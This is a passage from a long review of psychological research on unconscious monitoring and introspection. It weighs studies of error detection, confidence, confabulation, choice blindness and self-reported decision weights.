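Siegler and Stern treated this combination of fast answers and missing reports as evidence of unconscious discovery. Eaves and colleagues treated it as a false alarm and classified these people as not having found the shortcut, because participants in a pilot study had described their methods clearly, in detail and with certainty. That is a weak reason, since people can describe their own reasoning with certainty and in detail and still be wrong.

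In the pilot study, Eaves and colleagues told 20 people to work from left to right until they heard the word "switch". Their method detected the switch in all 20, but for three of them it also signalled a change before the instruction. If those three followed the instruction, response times alone can make it look as if someone is using a shortcut when they are not. The researchers then tightened their criteria, so false alarms should have been rarer in the main experiments, but they cannot say how much rarer.

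Some of the 28 people may therefore have used the shortcut without knowing it. Others may have become faster for a different reason, and a few may have known but not said so. When Eaves and colleagues asked people why they had not used the shortcut, they fairly often answered "BODMAS", the acronym British schools use to teach the order of operations. Some people wrongly take it to mean that addition must come before subtraction. Anyone who believed this might be reluctant to admit breaking the rule.

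### How much unconscious adjustment survives

By a rough estimate, unconscious adjustment could account for anywhere from none to two-thirds of the switching in the first building sticks experiment. It accounts for none if the researchers missed 14 aware students and nobody else adapted. It accounts for about two-thirds (55 × .17, or 9.4, out of 14.2) if the researchers classified everyone correctly, an unconscious process shifted all 55 students' choices by .17, and the 18 aware students shifted further because they noticed the change.

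Some students were probably unaware of the change. Those who could not report it shifted in the same direction in all three experiments, and a second task did not noticeably reduce this shift. Misclassification could explain these results only if the researchers missed a great many students who had noticed enough to act on the change. Siegler and Stern also found that a new strategy can affect children's performance before they report it, even when they are questioned immediately.

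But these results do not support the claim in Reder and Schunn's subtitle that implicit learning and memory govern strategy choice. Students who reported the change shifted more than twice as much as the others, and conscious knowledge may well be part of the reason. The results do show that people can adjust modestly to a change in success rates without being able to report the change afterwards. Schunn, Lovett and Reder never asked these students whether they consciously knew which strategy was working better at the time.

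## Detecting errors and conflicts without reporting them

In the building sticks experiments, students had to report a change that had happened 30 problems earlier. A single mistake is easier to study because it happens at a known moment, and a researcher can ask about it a second or two later. People may also slow down after a mistake, correct it, lose confidence, or show a characteristic change in the brain's electrical activity. Any of these could be evidence of monitoring without awareness if it follows a mistake that the person doesn't report.

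### Typists and the words on the screen

In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly altered what skilled typists saw as they typed. The computer corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. As *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes, the typists' speed and their reports then came apart:

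| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Typing speed afterwards | Typist's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | The error | Slower | Error |
| An error | The correct word | Slower | No error |
| The correct word | An inserted error | Unchanged | Error |

Logan and Crump explain this with two control loops. An outer loop chooses the words and checks the result on the screen, while an inner loop controls the keystrokes. On their account, the slowing comes from the inner loop and the report from the outer one. Typists seem partly aware of this arrangement, since they say they use the screen more often than any other source of information to spot errors.

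However, the reports may not show that the typists failed to notice their slips. A typist who feels her finger slip and then sees the right word has conflicting evidence. She may reasonably trust the screen, since she has no reason to suspect that the computer fixed her mistake. Her "no" would then be a considered judgement about a slip she had briefly felt. It would be fairer to ask her whether her fingers had slipped, regardless of what the screen showed.

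Typists could also slow down after real errors, but not after inserted ones, without detecting the errors even unconsciously. A finger that has hit the wrong key may be badly placed for the next one, and whatever caused the error, such as an awkward sequence of letters, may still be causing trouble. Inserted errors have neither effect.

### Corrections that typists did not report

Corrections are harder to explain in this way, because someone who presses backspace and types a different letter is responding to the error itself. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) played people recordings of seven- and eight-letter words and gave them 1.8 seconds to type each one. Participants then said whether they had made an error. Pinet and Nozari stressed in the instructions that a corrected error still counted.

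In the first study, 60 people used backspace in 900 of their incorrect responses and denied having made an error in 173 of them, or 19%. In the second, 85 people had to type out their answers, so that a single wrong key could not turn a "yes" into a "no". They denied having made an error in 394 of 3,817 responses with a backspace, or 10%. The computer then asked whether they had tried to correct anything. People who had denied an error got this question only if they had used backspace, so being asked was a strong hint that they had, but they still said no in 241 of the 394 cases.

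Forgetting is a less likely explanation here than in the building sticks experiments, because the question came within a couple of seconds. Pinet and Nozari tried to rule it out. They reasoned that people remember the beginning and end of a list best, so they should forget corrections in the middle of a word most often. Unreported corrections were at least as common at the two ends as in the middle. This is a weak test, because the pattern comes from studies where people recall many items in order, and there is little reason to expect it when someone has to remember only whether she corrected a word.

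Careless answers are a bigger worry. In the second study, participants claimed 825 times to have attempted a correction when they had not pressed backspace. Some may have been about to press it when time ran out, but if people so often report corrections they did not make, they presumably also deny some that they noticed making. The second question doesn't fully solve this problem, because a person who has just said she made no error would have to contradict herself to admit that she tried to correct one.

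After pressing backspace, people took an average of 164 milliseconds to type the next letter when they did not report the correction and 182 when they did. Carelessness alone would not explain this difference. People also left 23% of the corrections that produced the right word unreported, compared with 11% of those that did not. Pinet and Nozari suggest that when only one alternative to the wrong letter is active in the typist's mind, she can make the correction before the error attracts her attention. When several letters compete, the correction is more likely to fail and takes longer, which gives her more time to notice the error.

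Logan proposed that typists must deliberately restart a word's plan to correct the word. The typing data make it likely that typists truly don't notice some of the corrections they leave unreported. If so, correction doesn't always require a deliberate restart. The share of unreported corrections that go unnoticed is still very uncertain.

### The brain's response to an unnoticed error

Researchers can also look for signs of error detection in electrical recordings from the scalp. They align the recordings from many trials to the moment of response and average them, which removes most of the unrelated activity. The averages for errors and correct responses differ in two main ways. The *error-related negativity*, or ERN, is a sharp negative change in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the error. The *error positivity*, or Pe, is a slower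 positive change between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the error.

The ERN starts too early to depend on seeing or feeling the wrong movement. A common explanation is that the brain compares a copy of the command it sent to the muscles with the response the task required, and that a mismatch between the two produces the ERN.

Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, tested whether this happens when people don't notice an error. Fifteen students had to look away from a circle that flashed on a screen. A sudden flash attracts the eyes, so people often glance towards it first. After each trial, participants pressed a key if they thought they had glanced towards the circle. They glanced the wrong way on about 19% of trials and reported only about two-fifths of these errors, although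 their eyes turned back after nearly all of them.

Reported and unreported errors produced an error-related negativity (ERN) of similar size, but the error positivity (Pe) was much smaller after unreported errors. People responded more slowly after errors they had reported, taking 349 milliseconds to respond correctly compared with 323 for correct responses overall, but did not slow down after unreported errors (321 milliseconds). The brain thus seems to register errors that people cannot report, but without making them more cautious on the next trial.

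Errors that participants half-noticed but did not report probably explain only part of the result. Participants may have half-noticed many of the unreported errors, and Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no report is too crude to capture this. But if half-noticed errors were common enough to account for the whole ERN, they should also have produced a substantial Pe. The Pe after unreported errors was small and only just distinguishable from the activity after correct responses.

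A better objection is that the experiment had only 15 participants and could easily have missed a moderate difference in ERN size between reported and unreported errors. Other studies have found larger ERNs after errors that people report. In light of such findings, *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2013) concluded that researchers could no longer take for granted that ERN size is unrelated to awareness, or that people detect errors without being aware of them.

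*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* replies that something unconscious must still produce the smaller ERN after unreported errors. It adds that a strong early signal may make people aware of an error, in which case the ERN would be larger after reported errors without depending on awareness. This is a good reply if participants did not notice the unreported errors. If some participants noticed a few of them and did not say so, those few could produce a small ERN in the average.

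People also make errors too slight to count as responses. A muscle that would press the wrong key may tense briefly before the person presses the right one. According to *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, these partial errors produce a clear ERN but no Pe, which suggests that people rarely notice them. But this inference assumes that the Pe measures awareness. Researchers would have to ask people about partial errors to know whether they notice them.

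### When people cannot see the target

Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, seemed to find the opposite of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then surrounded its location with letters, which made the digit hard to see. Participants pressed a key to show whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was right.

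Errors produced an ERN only when participants said they had seen the digit. This was true even among trials where the letters followed after exactly 50 milliseconds, when people sometimes saw the digit and sometimes did not, so the result was not just due to the digit being easier to see on some trials than on others.

The two experiments deprived people of different information. People who have to look away from a visible flash know what they should do but may not know what their eyes did, whereas people who have to classify an invisible digit know which key they pressed but not which key was right. If the ERN comes from comparing the response with the correct one, it should occur in the first case but not the second. Charles and colleagues likewise regard the conflict between the results as superficial. The results suggest that people can register an error without noticing their own movement,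 but that the ERN requires some grasp of what the right response was.

Participants could judge their answers on unseen digits somewhat better than chance, even without an ERN. In the first experiment, which put them under strong time pressure, they did so even though the answers themselves were no better than guesses. Charles and colleagues suggest that people answered before they had fully processed the visual information, and that this processing continued while they waited to judge the answer.

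In a pilot study, most participants said "error" whenever they had not seen the digit, so Charles and colleagues told participants that even a random answer had a 50% chance of being right and asked them to guess. As with other very sensitive tests, better-than-chance answers do not show that people were conscious of the information they used. An experimenter who relied on what people volunteered would not have detected that they had this information.

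People can also be fully aware of an error that produces no ERN. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025), participants pressed one of three keys to identify the middle letter in a row. The letters around it always belonged to a different key, so pressing that key was always wrong. On a third of trials the middle letter was missing, so participants could not know the right answer but could still know when they had chosen a wrong one.

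Of the 33 participants, 21 were good at detecting these errors and reported 82% of them. Their errors produced a Pe but no detectable ERN, which fits the idea that the ERN requires a correct response to compare with. It is less clear that the ERN was completely absent, because the invisible-letter trials had no correct responses to serve as a baseline. Dumsky and colleagues found no ERN when they used correct responses from trials with a briefly visible letter, but a small negative difference when they used trials with a letter visible for longer. More convincingly, within the invisible-letter trials, errors that people could detect and guesses that they could not judge produced almost identical activity in the first 100 milliseconds.

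The participants who reported these errors may have inferred them from which key they had pressed, since they knew that the key for the surrounding letters was always wrong. A correct report of an error, like a correct report of a strategy, may be an inference that an observer could also make.

### Conflict in reasoning

Unlike a slip of the finger, a reasoning error may seem right to the person who makes it. Psychologists study such errors with problems in which a stereotype and the stated proportions favour different answers. In an example from a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, there is a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, but his description makes him sound like a doctor. Most people answer "doctor". In the no-conflict version, the description and the proportions would favour the same answer.

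In 2008 Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic asked people to solve such problems while thinking aloud. People hardly ever mentioned the proportions, but when the proportions conflicted with the description, they took longer to answer and looked back at the proportions more often than when there was no conflict. In *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman asked people how confident they were in their answers. People who followed the stereotype were clearly less confident when it conflicted with the proportions. De Neys and colleagues concluded that people seem to recognise that their intuitive answers are not fully justified.

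*Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* (2023) found the same pattern with less extreme proportions. People who gave the stereotypical answer to conflict problems were slower, less confident, and took longer to say how confident they were. So the proportions very likely affected even the people whose answers ignored them, but it is less clear that anything in those people detected a conflict.

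Slower answers do not require a process that checks for conflict. Suppose a person adds up the evidence for each answer and responds when one is ahead by 12 points. The description gives "doctor" 3 points a second, and the proportions give 1 point a second to whichever answer they support. If both support "doctor", the lead grows by 4 points a second and she answers after three seconds. If the proportions support "nurse", the lead grows by only 2 points a second and she takes six seconds. She may also be less confident simply because the answer took her longer. Models of this type have led some researchers to question how much they can learn from response times about whether people reason intuitively or deliberately.

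*When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022) challenges De Neys and colleagues' conclusion more directly. Its four experiments included problems in which the proportions were irrelevant, as they would be in Paul's case if somebody had picked him because of his description instead of drawing him at random. People should ignore the proportions in such problems, but they were still slower and less confident when the proportions went against the stereotype. This was also true of people who gave the answer that the proportions favoured.

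These results suggest that people respond to any disagreement between the description and the numbers. This is still a form of monitoring if the disagreement makes them reconsider, and it would often be useful, because proportions usually matter. But it doesn't show that people sense a mistake in their reasoning, since they may feel the same doubt when they are right to ignore the numbers.

The studies also provide weaker evidence of unawareness than people's silence while thinking aloud might suggest. A participant who lowers her confidence from 90% to 75% has reported a doubt but not its source. She may not know the source, or she may have noticed the proportions, dismissed them and not mentioned them. Asking her immediately what made her less sure would help to distinguish these possibilities.

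### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues use the term *feeling of rightness* for the sense, when an answer comes to mind, that it is correct. It differs from the feeling of knowing, which concerns an answer that a person has yet to find. In a 2011 study, Thompson and two colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it.

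The feeling that an answer is right depends partly on how easily the answer came. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and the speed of that answer makes it feel right. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Someone whose first answer feels right has little reason to check it.

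In a 2017 review, Rakefet Ackerman and Thompson included the feeling that an answer is right in a general account of how people monitor and control their reasoning. People use such feelings to decide whether to continue, stop or try another approach, but the feelings rest on cues such as ease and familiarity. If this account is correct, a person can accurately report that an answer feels right and still be wrong about why. For example, she may say it feels right because she checked the sum, when it feels right because it came quickly.

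The conflict studies fit this account well. Proportions that conflict with the description may make an answer come less easily, and people may feel the resulting doubt without knowing its cause. This explanation doesn't require people to judge unconsciously that the answer is wrong, or to consciously compare the stereotype with the numbers. It also explains why irrelevant numbers can cause doubt.

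### How well confidence separates right from wrong

A person's average confidence does not show how good she is at monitoring her answers. Someone who is 90% sure of everything may be right 90% of the time and still have no idea which answers are wrong. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose that someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions and says after each whether she was guessing or had some confidence:

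| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Some confidence | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Guess | 21 | 29 | 42% |

She expressed confidence in 25 of her 46 right answers (54%) and 25 of her 54 wrong ones (46%). Her confidence is therefore slightly informative. If the two percentages were equal, it would tell an observer nothing about which answers were right. Psychologists often convert them into standard-deviation units with *z*, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and subtract one from the other:

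*d*′₂ = *z*(share of right answers given with confidence) − *z*(share of wrong answers given with confidence)

In this example, *d*′₂ is about 0.2. A value of zero would mean no sensitivity.

People can use knowledge successfully without knowing that they have it, so their confidence doesn't always reflect what they know. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an artificial grammar experiment in which people learned from strings of letters that followed hidden rules. When they later classified new strings and said they were literally guessing, they were right 65% of the time.

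### Blind insight

*Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported the reverse. It combined eight experiments in which 450 people memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. The researchers tested whether, among people whose judgements were no better than chance, confidence was still informative about which judgements were correct.

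Some participants who know a little about the rules will do badly through bad luck, and will probably do better on the next set of strings. Scott and colleagues therefore selected people using the first three-quarters of their judgements and analysed only the last quarter. Thirty-three people with usable data had performed at or below chance. They continued to perform at about chance, but their *d*′₂ was 0.23, close to that of the people who had performed above chance.

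As the table above shows, these 33 people were right on 42% of their guesses and 50% of the judgements they had some confidence in. Their confidence ratings were therefore related to their accuracy, although their judgements showed no knowledge of the rules.

*Signal detection theory*, a standard theory of confidence, cannot easily explain this. According to the theory, each string feels familiar to a person to some degree, and she says that it follows the rules if its familiarity exceeds a certain level. Her confidence depends on how far its familiarity is from that level. If familiarity doesn't help her tell which strings follow the rules, then a very familiar string is no more likely to follow them than a slightly familiar one, and her confidence shouldn't indicate whether she is right.

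Participants in Charles and colleagues' study could have gained information between answering and judging their answers, but Scott and colleagues set no time limit, so their participants had little reason to answer before they were ready. Pressing the wrong key could not explain the result either. If people knew something about the rules and called an answer a guess when they noticed they had pressed the wrong key, their confident answers should have been right about 58% of the time. Simulations also made two statistical explanations unlikely, including one in which participants' standards for accepting a string varied enough to hide what they knew.

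Scott and colleagues suggest that people may have monitored their errors without awareness and felt less confident when they were wrong. This can be only a partial explanation, because moving wrong answers from the confident group to the guesses lowers accuracy on the guesses and raises it on the confident answers, but leaves overall accuracy unchanged. If someone is right half the time overall and gives equal numbers of guesses and confident answers, then being right on 42% of the guesses means being right on 58% of the confident answers. The participants were right on only 50% of their confident answers, so some of the difference may reflect unusually unlucky guesses in the last quarter.

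Caution is also warranted because the last quarter contained only 15 or 16 judgements per person, and Scott and colleagues could include only people who had both right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. They had first tried selecting people on half of their judgements, but abandoned this because those people then performed above chance. That was a sensible reason to change the method, but it meant they chose the final group partly by looking at the data. With 33 people and a *p*-value of .028, the result suggests that confidence can draw on information that a person's answers do not, but it is too weak to establish this. A stronger test would fix the selection rule in advance and collect several times as many judgements from each person.

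## How people produce explanations of their own thinking

A person whose confidence drops because the stated proportions conflict with a stereotype may not know why she feels less sure, but she will probably give a reason if an experimenter asks. People explain their actions quite fluently, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tried to work out where these explanations come from in *Telling More Than We Can Know*.

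Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain their behaviour, they usually rely on theories about what causes that sort of behaviour and pick a plausible cause, rather than observing the actual one. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies had not been present. People who grow up in the same culture share many of these theories, so they tend to give the same explanations. These are often correct, but a correct explanation does not show that the person observed anything in his own mind.

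### Stockings and detergents

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, nearly everyone said no.

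It is less clear what the right answer would have been. A shopper might work from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. Newell and Shanks point out that she would often end up with the pair on the right without caring where it was. She could then truthfully deny choosing it for its position. But Nisbett and Wilson do not mention anyone describing such a rule either.

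*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. The shopper might be able to describe how she compared the stockings without knowing what made the last pair seem better. This is a good objection to the conclusion that people know nothing about how they decide, but a much weaker defence of their answers to "why" questions, which are about causes.

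In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named examples of categories, such as detergents. Learning a related pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide" for detergent, from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could remember nearly all of the pairs.

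With an effect of this size, about half of the students who gave the expected answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for them, and partly right for the others if the word pair worked only on people who already knew the brand well. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

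When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But these answers bore little relation to the real effects. For some target words, no students reported an influence. For another, the students who reported an influence outnumbered those estimated to have been influenced by more than two to one.

People also make mistakes about how they solved a problem. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone. Everyone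 in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose to study situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that they were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting what had influenced them. Their studies therefore show that sincere explanations can be badly wrong, but not how often they are wrong in everyday life.

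### Why observers give the same explanations

Nisbett and Wilson's most important evidence comes from describing the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asking them how likely each pair was to produce the expected answer. These observers' guesses tended to agree with the participants' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the pairs' real effects.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the same comparison in more detail. Women read a long job application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants judged the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced their judgement. Observers read no application and only said how facts of this kind would influence them. The correlations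 were:

| Judgement | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .84 | .14 |
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |

Participants were very accurate about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. Most people know that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent.

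The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares averages for only five facts and is therefore very imprecise. Averages can also hide accurate reports. If the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less, its average effect would be near zero even if every participant reported her own reaction correctly. Critics who reanalysed the data in 1978 concluded that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that participants did have access to their mental processes.

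Suppose, though, that participants and observers do give the same answers. If an observer can produce a report from a brief description of the situation, a participant could produce it that way too. Her report therefore gives no reason to think that she has *privileged access* to her own states, meaning a way of knowing them that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks.

When a participant and an observer give the same explanation for the participant's judgment, their agreement doesn't show how either of them reached that explanation, so it doesn't show that the participant lacks introspective access. She may have noticed that a person's academic record impressed her, while the observer worked out that it would. Similarly, two people may both say that it is noon, one after looking at a clock and the other after looking at the position of the sun.

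Shared mistakes are more informative, because participants and observers who wrongly name the same causes are probably relying on the same theory. Even then, the participants may have had better information that they did not use. A plausible theory comes to mind easily, and someone who already has an answer has little reason to search her memory for another. Adair and Spinner (1981) also argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of participants' access to their own thinking.

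Nisbett and Wilson wanted to count people as aware of an influence only if their reports were more accurate than an observer's. This is a sensible standard of evidence but a poor definition of awareness. In one of their examples, a stranger hits a man and walks away, and the man can accurately say why he dislikes the stranger. Anyone who heard the story could give the same reason, so by this definition the man would be unaware of it.

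### Reasons for choices people did not make

The stocking and detergent studies found errors by comparing groups, so nobody can tell which individuals were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual mistakes. The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

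Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. The overall figure rises to at most 26% if it includes switches that people said afterwards they had noticed. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment confirmed that participants had not simply been afraid to say that something odd was happening.

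The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found the reasons just as detailed, emotional and confident after a switch as after an ordinary choice. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the new photograph. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. So people can retain some information about why they made a choice even when they don't notice that its result has changed.

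*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that researchers have since extended the method beyond faces and that, even after accounting for attention, engagement and social effects, many people still don't notice that their choices have been switched.

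The experiment is convincing evidence that people can give normal-sounding reasons for a choice they never made, but weaker evidence that they invent their reasons for ordinary choices. Someone holding the photograph she really chose may remember why she chose it. It is also easy for a person looking at a face to misinterpret "Why did you choose her?" as "What do you like about her?" A participant who mentions the woman's dark hair may be answering the second question accurately but the first one falsely.

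In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but had an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their choices. They report that people missed 79.6% of the switches in the original version but detected 80% with guidance. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions but can become aware of this through specific mental acts.

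Guidance clearly made a difference, but to detect a switch, people only need to remember which face they chose. A careful conversation about the choice could strengthen that memory without revealing why they made it. A useful control would be an equally long conversation about what the two women looked like. If this helped just as much, the improvement would come more from memory for faces than from introspection.

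*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) proposes a more general explanation of why guidance might help. People concentrating on something else can miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through a scene, although they would easily see it if they paid attention. Morris suggests that people miss some of their own mental processes for the same reason. For instance, they might notice that they are judging how common murder is by trying to think of examples, but not how their memory finds each example. Morris describes the existing evidence as circumstantial. If he is right, a failure to report a process shows only that the person didn't notice it under those conditions.

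### What people can put into words

In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a model of when people's reports about their thinking are reliable. On this model, people can accurately say what they are attending to at the moment. They can simply speak a thought that is already in words, but they have to find words for an image, which may slow them down but need not change what they think next.

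Someone calculating 17 × 13 might say, "Ten 17s are 170, three 17s are 51, so 221." She is aware of these numbers, so she can report them as she goes. She probably cannot say how her memory produced 21 when she multiplied 3 by 7, because she was aware only of the answer.

Asking her to explain each step could change how she does the rest of the problem, because she has to think about things that may not have crossed her mind while she was calculating, such as why she started with ten 17s. If she had no conscious reason for starting there, she will have to infer one. Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguished thinking aloud from explaining oneself.

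People who explain their thinking after a delay may fill in forgotten details by describing the method they usually use. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it to retrieve, however soon the question comes.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished the contents of the mind from the processes that produce them. They accepted that people know a great deal about their own sensations, plans and past experiences. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson replied that he had reported an intermediate result and had not explained how his uncle's surname came to mind.

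They are right about the memory process, but a list of intermediate results can include most of what an experimenter wants to know. If a student says that she worked out 170 and then 51, the experimenter knows which strategy she used. The two sides therefore disagree less about this kind of report than their conclusions suggest.

Thinking aloud is better evidence that people had the thoughts they mention than that they had no others. A thought may pass too quickly for someone to say it, which makes it hard to interpret what De Neys and Glumicic's participants left unsaid.

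The model makes it possible to sort questions by what a person can use to answer them:

| Question | What the answer can draw on | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| What are you thinking now? | Current thoughts | Leaving something out |
| What did you just do? | Fresh memories of those thoughts | Forgetting a brief or unimportant step |
| What did you usually do in this session? | Memories of many separate occasions | Describing a typical method instead |
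| How much did this feature matter to you? | Conscious priorities, remembered choices and general theories | Mistaking what ought to matter for what did |
| Why did you choose that? | A conscious reason, if there was one | Inferring a plausible cause |

The order is only approximate. Someone who thinks "I'll take the train because it's cheaper" can accurately answer a "why" question a moment later. Questions about how much a feature mattered are the hardest to place, because people could answer them by introspection or by any of several kinds of inference.

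### How much each feature mattered

Researchers can check answers to these questions by asking people to make many choices and estimating a *decision weight* for each feature, which measures how strongly it affects their choices. In the simplest model, a person gives each option a total value:

value = (weight of feature 1 × rating on feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × rating on feature 2) + …

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. A large home with a poor kitchen, rated 0.9 and 0.2, has a value of 0.715. A smaller home with an excellent kitchen, rated 0.5 and 1, has a value of 0.575, so she should choose the large one. Researchers work backwards from her choices to find the weights that best explain them, then compare these fitted weights with the ones she states.

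In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind, mostly of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people said they gave each factor and the weights fitted to their judgements, but almost all found some agreement too. Nisbett and Wilson thought the professionals were just repeating what they had learned in training. They recommended asking people for their weights before they made any judgements, or asking what weights the average stockbroker would use.

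More recent work has found much better agreement. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), asked people to make 100 choices between two homes or two films. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's insight by assuming everyone weighed and added up all the features. In their 2025 studies, only 40% of people seemed to choose this way.

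The average correlation between the weights people said they gave to features and the weights fitted to their choices was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the average correlations only to .75 and .82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance.

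In a separate survey, 147 decision scientists predicted the results for homes. They predicted almost exactly how accurately people would report their method, but expected an average correlation of only .44 for the weights. Only three predicted a correlation as high as .80.

Morris and colleagues repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with better-informed observers. Each observer saw all of another person's choices and earned more for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlations were still lower than those of the people who made the choices, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. They were also less likely to identify the correct method. The people who made the choices must therefore have used something the observers lacked.

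Accurate reports may not have come from introspection on the choices themselves. A person who hates noise may already know this about herself and be able to give traffic a high weight before seeing any homes. Morris and colleagues think this kind of prior knowledge is unlikely to explain everything, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at describing people with backgrounds similar to their own. Neither result rules out the explanation for the person who hates noise, since she can know this without ever having rented a home, and an observer of the same age and race may not mind noise.

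A better test would be to ask people in advance how much weight they give each factor, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested. If people were just as accurate before making any choices, their reports would show that they know their preferences, but not that they know how they made these particular decisions. If they became more accurate after choosing, and improved more than observers who had seen the same choices, introspection would be a much more convincing explanation.

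The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because the features appeared in a table and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. If Morris is right that people miss many mental processes through inattention, this instruction may have improved their reports. The results are good evidence that people can know which stated features guided their choices. They do not conflict with the stocking study, where the cause was the position of the stockings, which nobody had reason to think about.

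### When a formula seems to lack self-insight

When stated and fitted weights differ, the person is not always wrong, because the fitted weights can be wrong too. In a study of university admissions, researchers tested this by building a statistical formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether an applicant would receive an offer, so they knew all seven weights. But when they analysed the formula's predictions in the same way as human judgements, the analysis identified only five of the seven as reliable influences.

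The formula used all seven pieces of information, but the researchers' analysis detected fewer. If a person had made the same judgments and said that she used seven, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that she overestimated the number. Studies of human judges typically find such overestimates, and psychologists have often taken them as a sign of poor self-insight. But a standard analysis can undercount the information a person used, because it can miss a small influence or assume that people combine information in a way that they do not.

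Some of the apparent errors in the older studies may have come from the fitted weights, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how good people's insight was. Morris and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by simulating people with known weights and checking that their analysis recovered those weights. They point out that any remaining errors in the fitted weights would probably make participants look less accurate than they were.

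### What a participant in a success-rate experiment could report

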